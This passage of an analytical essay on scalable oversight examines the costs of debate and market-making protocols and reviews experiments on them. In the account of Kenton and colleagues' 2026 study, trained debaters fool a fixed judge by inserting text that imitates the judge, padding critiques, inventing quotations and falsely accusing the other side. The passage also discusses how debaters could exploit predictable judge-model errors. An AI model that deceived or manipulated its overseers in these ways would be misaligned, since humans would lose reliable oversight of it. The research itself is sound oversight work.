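For a question of n bits, the number of model queries in doubly-efficient debate grows as nᶜ, where c is a constant that depends on the type of problem. This is also the number of steps in the full argument, T, so if n is 1,000 and c is 2, the argument has about a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, as T log T. If people always agree about each step, the number of human judgements does not grow with T.

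When people disagree, the judge must poll them about the disputed step, and the number of opinions needed grows as K², where K measures how strongly errors in the steps can affect the conclusion. The poll saves human effort only if K² is much smaller than T. The proof also uses large constants. Even when K is 1, the printed protocol requires about 20 million opinions whenever Bob objects, because it has to estimate to within 1/600 the share of people who accept the step.

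These constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a computer-checked version uses different ones, but either way the precision requires many answers. In the caffeine example, where Alice says that three quarters of people would find a flaw in a study, a poll would need about 270,000 answers for a standard error of 1/1,200. With 100 raters, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which may be good enough for training but is too large for the theorem.

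The bound for prover-estimator debate is more complicated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the number of queries to Alice's model in one debate as growing in proportion to:

q · 2³ᵠ · n · d³ / η²

The symbols are:

- q, the number of subclaims in each split;
- n, the length of the question in bits;
- d, the number of successive splits;
- η, the margin by which Alice's average payoff may exceed what her correct answers earn her.

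The exponential factor arises because Bob assigns a probability to each of the 2ᵠ combinations of true and false subclaims. The number of adjustments needed to construct his strategy grows with the number of combinations, and each adjustment updates all of them, which gives 2²ᵠ. The proof multiplies by 2ᵠ once more because Bob has to output the whole distribution. The construction seems to compute that distribution already, so this last factor may be avoidable. The table includes the smaller factor, 2²ᵠ, for comparison.

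| Subclaims per split | Combinations | q · 2²ᵠ | q · 2³ᵠ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10.5 million | about 10.7 billion |

The d³ arises because all the rounds share the permitted margin of error. With more rounds, Bob's probabilities must be more precise, which contributes a factor of d², and he has to produce them d times, which contributes the remaining factor of d.

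Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol takes less work than writing out the full argument when the argument is very stable, meaning that ρ is much smaller than q. Their equilibrium theorem implies a stricter condition. It sets η to ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, where ε is the target error rate, so dividing by η² multiplies the work by ρ²ᵈ⁺². The full argument has up to qᵈ pieces, so for large enough d, the protocol can take less work only if ρ² is less than q.

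An argument that needs six of its ten subclaims meets this condition, because ρ is 2 and q is 10. But if n is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the bound falls below the size of the full argument only when d reaches 58, at which point the argument has 10⁵⁸ pieces. This calculation ignores constant factors that the theorem leaves unspecified, but it suggests that the theorem guarantees no saving on any argument people would actually use. A trained system might still do much better than the bound.

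In practice, developers would train a network to give Bob's probabilities directly instead of building him out of billions of calls to Alice. The bound limits how much more computing power Bob might need than Alice, and a real Bob could need far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest reading his estimates from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of its answer, or asking it the same question several times. The first method takes one call. With the second, 100 repetitions would still leave a standard error of 0.05 for a claim he thinks is equally likely to be true or false.

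Updating Bob several times for each update to Alice increases the amount of training needed. If trainers update Bob five times for every update to Alice, and use a new batch of debates each time, they need six batches to update Alice once.

### How many debates before training learns anything

Using few resources per debate helps little if training needs an enormous number of debates. In naive recursive debate with q subclaims per split and d splits, a Bob who has to guess finds an obfuscated error only once in about qᵈ debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that prover-estimator debate needs only about ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal. If q and d are both 10 and ρ is 2, that is about 1,000 debates instead of 10 billion.

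The smaller figure may be too low, because it does not account for random variation in the rewards. In this example, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/2,048. If her payoff typically varies by 0.5 from one debate to the next, reducing the standard error to 1/2,048 would take about a million debates. This is still 10,000 times fewer than naive recursion needs. But each debate ends with a human judgement, and at one minute each, a million judgements would take as long as the 100,000 ten-minute debates described earlier.

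Most of the rewards in prover-estimator debate don't require a human judgement. With ten splits, Alice receives 12 rewards, and 11 of them depend only on her own claims and Bob's probabilities. Trainers could use these 11 to make Bob more consistent before paying for any judgements. These rewards would not be enough on their own, because Bob's probabilities can be perfectly consistent with each other and still be wrong.

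### Replacing the human judge with a model

A model that imitates the judge removes most of the work people have to do. If people judged only 1% of the 100,000 debates, they would need about 167 hours instead of 16,700. Such a model is even more useful for the marginal value reward, because it can record a decision after every message, which people would find tedious.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can already predict human judgements and use those predictions to plan their arguments. They still want real people to answer the judge's questions, so that the trained models make decisions people would agree with. A judge model learns from a limited number of human examples, while the debaters try out arguments on it throughout training.

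A judge model's mistakes do more harm if the debaters can predict them. If the model reverses 5% of verdicts at random, the average advantage of having the better case shrinks by 10%, and training takes somewhat longer. But if the mistakes all involve a certain style of argument, the debaters will learn to use that style.

Prover-estimator debate is especially sensitive to predictable mistakes by the judge because the judge's check carries the largest reward. Suppose 1% of debates end on a small claim the judge model gets completely wrong, and Alice can recognise these claims but Bob cannot. She could gain about 0.01 per debate on average, which in the example with ten splits is about 20 times the payoff the theorem guarantees her for honesty. Human judges make predictable mistakes too, but a model can judge many more debates, so the debaters have many more chances to find its mistakes.

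The judge model in market making has to be separate from the predictor and keep learning from real people. The predictor already forecasts the judge's belief, but using its last forecast in place of the judge's final belief would remove any connection to human opinion. A predictor that answered "yes" with certainty to every question would then have a loss of zero, and no argument could change its answer.

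Human spot checks can catch common mistakes but may miss rare ones. Suppose a flaw in the judge model affects one debate in 2,000 and gives Alice a full point each time, which is enough to double her guaranteed payoff for honesty in the example with ten splits. People rechecking 1,000 random debates would have about a 61% chance of never seeing it.

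## What experiments have found

Nobody has yet published results from training market making's two models against each other. The two existing implementations instead prompt ready-made language models to play the roles. Debate has a longer experimental record, which now includes training runs with fairly capable models.

### Market making with prompted models

Holmes built a toy version in June 2024 for a course on AI alignment. It showed that language models with publicly available weights could act as predictor and adversary. Holmes said the work "falls short of evaluating the effectiveness of the proposal".

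In 2025, Gho and colleagues tested whether the procedure makes answers more accurate. One model played both roles, with different prompts. The predictor gave a claim and its reasoning with each forecast, and the adversary replied in one sentence.

The experiment covered 16 models from three families and compared each model's last answer with its first. The questions came from five datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Scruples (everyday moral dilemmas), CommonsenseQA 2.0 (general knowledge), and the commonsense and justice parts of ETHICS. The table gives each family's average gain in percentage points.

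| Family | Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS commonsense | ETHICS justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7 | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| GPT | 5 | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

The −1.00 average for GPT seems to leave out the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, which gained 2.46 points on that dataset. The average across all five GPT models is −0.31.

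Individual models varied much more than these averages suggest, and 22 of the 80 results were losses. Qwen 8B gained between 11 and 18 points on every dataset. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy on four of the five datasets, by as much as 3.26 points. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, which accounts for most of its family's average gain on that dataset, and lost a little on both parts of ETHICS.

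Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because they are capable enough to use the arguments but still make plenty of mistakes that can be corrected. The largest Qwen model doesn't fit this pattern well, since it gained on all five datasets, including 13 points on Scruples.

A model's starting accuracy may explain some of the differences. In one of the published prompts, the question is whether it was wrong to use dishwashing liquid to clean the dishes. The predictor's forecast is already 0, so the adversary can only push it up, towards the wrong answer. Suppose an adversary's challenges make any model abandon 3% of its right answers and correct 20% of its wrong ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy would gain 6.2 points, while one that starts at 90% would lose 0.7.

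### Why this is not yet a test of Hubinger's proposal

In *AI safety via market making*, the predictor learns to forecast the final belief of a separate judge. Gho and colleagues compare the predictor's own final answer with the answer in the dataset and have no separate judge, so their results cannot show whether a predictor would learn to repeat a judge's mistakes.

The adversary also has no information that the predictor lacks, because both are the same model. Oversight is most useful when the models have information the judge lacks.

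Neither role is trained, so neither receives a reward. The adversary tries to move the forecast because its prompt tells it to, and the same prompt tells it not to make up information. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assume good faith and have not explored how deception would affect the method. Their experiment therefore has little bearing on whether training would make lying unprofitable, or on the dispute between Shah and Hubinger about where the forecasts would settle.

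The stopping rule, which requires three successive forecasts within 0.2 of each other, can also end the process while the answer is still changing. For example, the process would stop after forecasts of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, even though the predictor had just switched from "no" to "yes".

I think this experiment is closer to multi-agent debate than to debate before a judge, because it aims to get a better answer from models that are all trying to help. The natural baseline is therefore to ask the same model several times and take the most common answer. Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that multi-agent debate did worse than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Gho and colleagues compare the last answer only with the first, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

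The paper also reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but this is not good evidence that market making works better. The paper has no table of debate results and doesn't describe the debates, so readers cannot tell which models or questions the figure refers to. Its conclusion adds that debate had larger relative gains in some configurations. If debate improved more but still finished lower, it must have started lower, and the difference in final accuracy could come from the starting point.

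### What earlier debate experiments compared

Many debate experiments use consultancy as a baseline. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, often assigned at random, and the judge can ask it questions.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts mixed early results for debate. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about long passages. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported positive results with AI debaters that could read a passage hidden from the judge.

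*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered a wider range of tasks, including ones where the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no extra information. Debate did better than consultancy, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was fairly small. The experiment used models that had not been trained to debate, and the paper notes that the theoretical guarantees apply only after training has converged.

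Arnesen and colleagues did train debaters in 2024. Their training made judges more accurate in debate but not in consultancy.

### Scoring a protocol by what honesty earns

Most of these experiments measured how often the judge was right. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this measure can be misleading. In a small test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever the model said would be very accurate without overseeing anything. If the model started lying, the judge would still believe it.

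Random consultancy is also a weak baseline. Half the time, the judge hears only from an adviser defending the wrong answer, so judges unsurprisingly do better when they hear both sides.

Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much more an agent earns by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one:

log p(right) − log p(wrong)

Here p(right) is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after an agent has argued for it. In a separate run, the agent argues for the wrong answer, and p(wrong) is the probability the judge gives to that answer. The two need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. If the judge always believes the agent, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

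The experiments used the Brier score instead of the logarithm. The Brier score is based on squared errors and cannot become infinite. On this scale, the maximum score is 2, and 0 means that honesty earns no more than dishonesty.

| Protocol | Difference in the agent's score |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge answering alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

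Debate ranked first by a small margin. If the judge's belief does not depend on which side the agent takes, a score of 4p − 2 means the judge gave the right answer an average probability of p. By this conversion, the average probability was about 0.81 when the judge worked alone and 0.85 to 0.86 after debates in which both sides argued at the same time.

Consultancy scored far below the judge working alone. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking the adviser questions made the judge, GPT-4o-mini, easier to manipulate. Increasing the number of turns from two to four had no significant effect on debate, perhaps because the questions being debated were too simple to need a longer argument.

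The experiment was small, with 100 school maths problems, one judge and five debater set-ups, some of which included a calculator. Because prompts told the models which side to argue, the scores show which behaviour the protocol would reward, but not whether a model would learn it. The benchmark paper mentions market making as an alternative to debate but does not test it.

Engels and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also compared oversight in four games: debate, the party game mafia, finding backdoors in code, and a war game. At the same skill gap between overseer and model, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the model grew stronger. Because the games involve different tasks, this ranking cannot show which protocol would work best on the same question.

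### Training the judge as well

Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained models to use several protocols on the same tasks. They call the judge a verifier and the models that try to convince it provers. They compared:

- a single message from one prover;
- a debate between two provers;
- a conversation between the judge and one prover;
- separate conversations with two provers that cannot communicate with each other.

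The judge was trained to give the correct answer on examples with known answers. This is a major difference from debate and market making, which are meant for questions without known answers.

In a toy task, the judge had to decide whether two small networks of points and lines had the same structure. Its answers became almost perfect when it could exchange messages with one prover, but the other protocols did not improve them. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task. The judge can pick a point in one network and ask for the matching point in the other. This strategy is impossible if the judge cannot send messages, and it is harder to learn with two provers.

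The more realistic task was to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. GPT-4o-mini inserted subtle bugs into correct programs, usually by changing only a few characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and both went through eight rounds of fine-tuning.

Every protocol improved at least modestly on a judge trained alone. The largest gains, about 11%, came from the conversations with one prover and with two separate provers. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the judge got wrong every time. The protocol with two separate provers had the fewest such cases.

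Debate's weaker showing may partly reflect the training method. The judge initially rejected too many programs, and training made this bias worse because the fine-tuning data included only runs where the judge was right. Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the judge's guesses with the correct answers, using fewer replacements as training went on. This made the judge trained alone much more accurate and greatly reduced the number of cases that debate always got wrong. A change in the fine-tuning data could therefore alter the ranking of the protocols, so a single comparison is weak evidence about which design is best.

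### Debate training against a judge that can be fooled

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes closer to the intended use of debate. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge had no access to the correct answers and stayed fixed during training.

In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and earns a reward if the judge accepts it. In the debate, Bob critiques her solution before the judge votes. Alice's reward is the fraction of eight judge votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. The same model plays both roles.

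Without a critic, Alice soon learned to fool the judge by inserting text made to look as if it came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such text when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became superficial.

With a critic, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline, and did not decline afterwards. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The improvement at the peak is small, but the lasting accuracy may be more useful in practice, because developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked on questions without known answers, and so do not know when to stop training.

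The experiment also addresses the worry that debate training might cycle. Kenton and colleagues played earlier and later versions of the debaters against each other and saw no clear cycles.

But debate did not make the critic honest. Even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, Bob learned to criticise them because that earned it a reward. In early runs with no length limit, it exploited the judge's preference for long answers by writing longer and longer critiques, until it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, although this also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge if there are no such restrictions.

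They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Bob responded by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. She also used capital letters and made accusations against Bob.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier maths problems. The answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task left the model too little to learn, since it could already solve most of the problems before training.

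These results matter for market making because its adversary would also train against a judge with exploitable weaknesses. If the adversary could permanently change the judge's mind by pretending to be the judge, the predictor would learn to forecast the resulting belief. In debate, Bob has a reason to attack such a trick in every round, although he too may learn that inventing an error works better.

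### When a weak judge benefits

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* finds that, without training, debate is useful only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 2026, Gould and colleagues tried having the critic generate several arguments and choosing the best, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Rounds of criticism improved accuracy, but choosing the critic's best argument added little.

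In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each human participant judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence the verdict. The paper finds that debate helps people correct their judgments but not weaker AI judges, which raises doubts about using a weak model in place of a person. An oversight method could fail with an AI judge and still work with people, or appear to work with an AI judge whose weaknesses people do not share.

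### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate on reading comprehension questions. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash checked the final subclaims in place of a human judge.

The experiments started with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and later used models with three and eight billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly zero or negative. The prover barely changed from the original model.

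In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 0.5. This is part of the problem, because training has few good examples to reward if the prover rarely produces a sensible argument.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and say it is not merely due to scale. I don't think their experiment can establish this, because they list small models, limited computing power and shallow argument trees among its limitations. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days.

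Their training also differs from the protocol. They trained the estimator to match another model's verdicts on the subclaims. In the protocol, the estimator receives the opposite of the prover's reward, and the judge is consulted only once, at the end. They say that their results do not refute the theory. They also did not test obfuscated arguments.

### More than two players

None of these experiments trained three or more debaters to compete before a judge. Hammond and Adam-Day used two provers with the same reward, and Kenton and colleagues gave Alice a second turn without adding another player. Other studies have larger groups of models confer and vote, but they don't test Irving's idea that extra competitors might discourage a losing debater from gambling on a lie.

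The marginal value reward is also untested. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for their information market, but it does not train advisers with this reward.

### A fair test of market making

A useful first experiment would give the predictor and the adversary a long passage and hide it from the judge. Each question would be whether a proposed answer about the passage was correct. The researchers would know the right answers but not use them in training. The judge would have to rely on the arguments, and the adversary could try to mislead it by quoting selectively.

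Researchers would train the predictor and adversary with Hubinger's losses, and train debaters from the same starting model. Both methods should have the same judge, the same number of final judgements and the same total computing budget, including the adversary's queries to the predictor. Both should also have equally good limits on argument length, since debate did badly without them. After training, they would compare the predictor's opening forecast with the debater's opening answer, because those are what a user would receive.

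Three more comparisons would help explain the results. A majority vote by the untrained model would show what extra computation can achieve. A predictor trained on the judge's beliefs without any arguments would show whether the adversary adds anything. A model trained on the correct answers would give a rough upper limit, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

For every question, researchers should record the opening forecast, the judge's final belief and the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "yes". If the forecast and the judge's final belief are both 0.2, the predictor has learned to predict the judge, but the arguments have not led the judge to the right answer. If the forecast is 0.5 and the judge finishes at 0.9, the arguments have worked but the predictor has not learned to anticipate them. If Shah's coin-flip objection is right, this second kind of error should occur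 when the adversary can make it hard to predict what it will reveal.

The benchmark's method of comparing the rewards for right and wrong answers would also work here. If the judge finally gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, a predictor that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.545, while one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 1.863. If the judge finishes at 0.5, both predictors have the same loss, so training would not favor the more accurate one.

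Once the forecasts have settled, researchers should train a new adversary against the finished predictor. If the new adversary can still move the forecasts, they settled only because the first one stopped finding arguments that worked. Some passages should also support long arguments with a planted error that is hard to find, because an average over easy questions would hide any weakness to obfuscation. They should also repeat part of the experiment with human judges, because there is evidence that people and weak models respond to debate differently.

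To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 72.6% and 74.7%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 7,000 questions for each method. They could use fewer if both methods answered the same questions. They would also need several training runs of each method, because one lucky run could produce a difference of two points.
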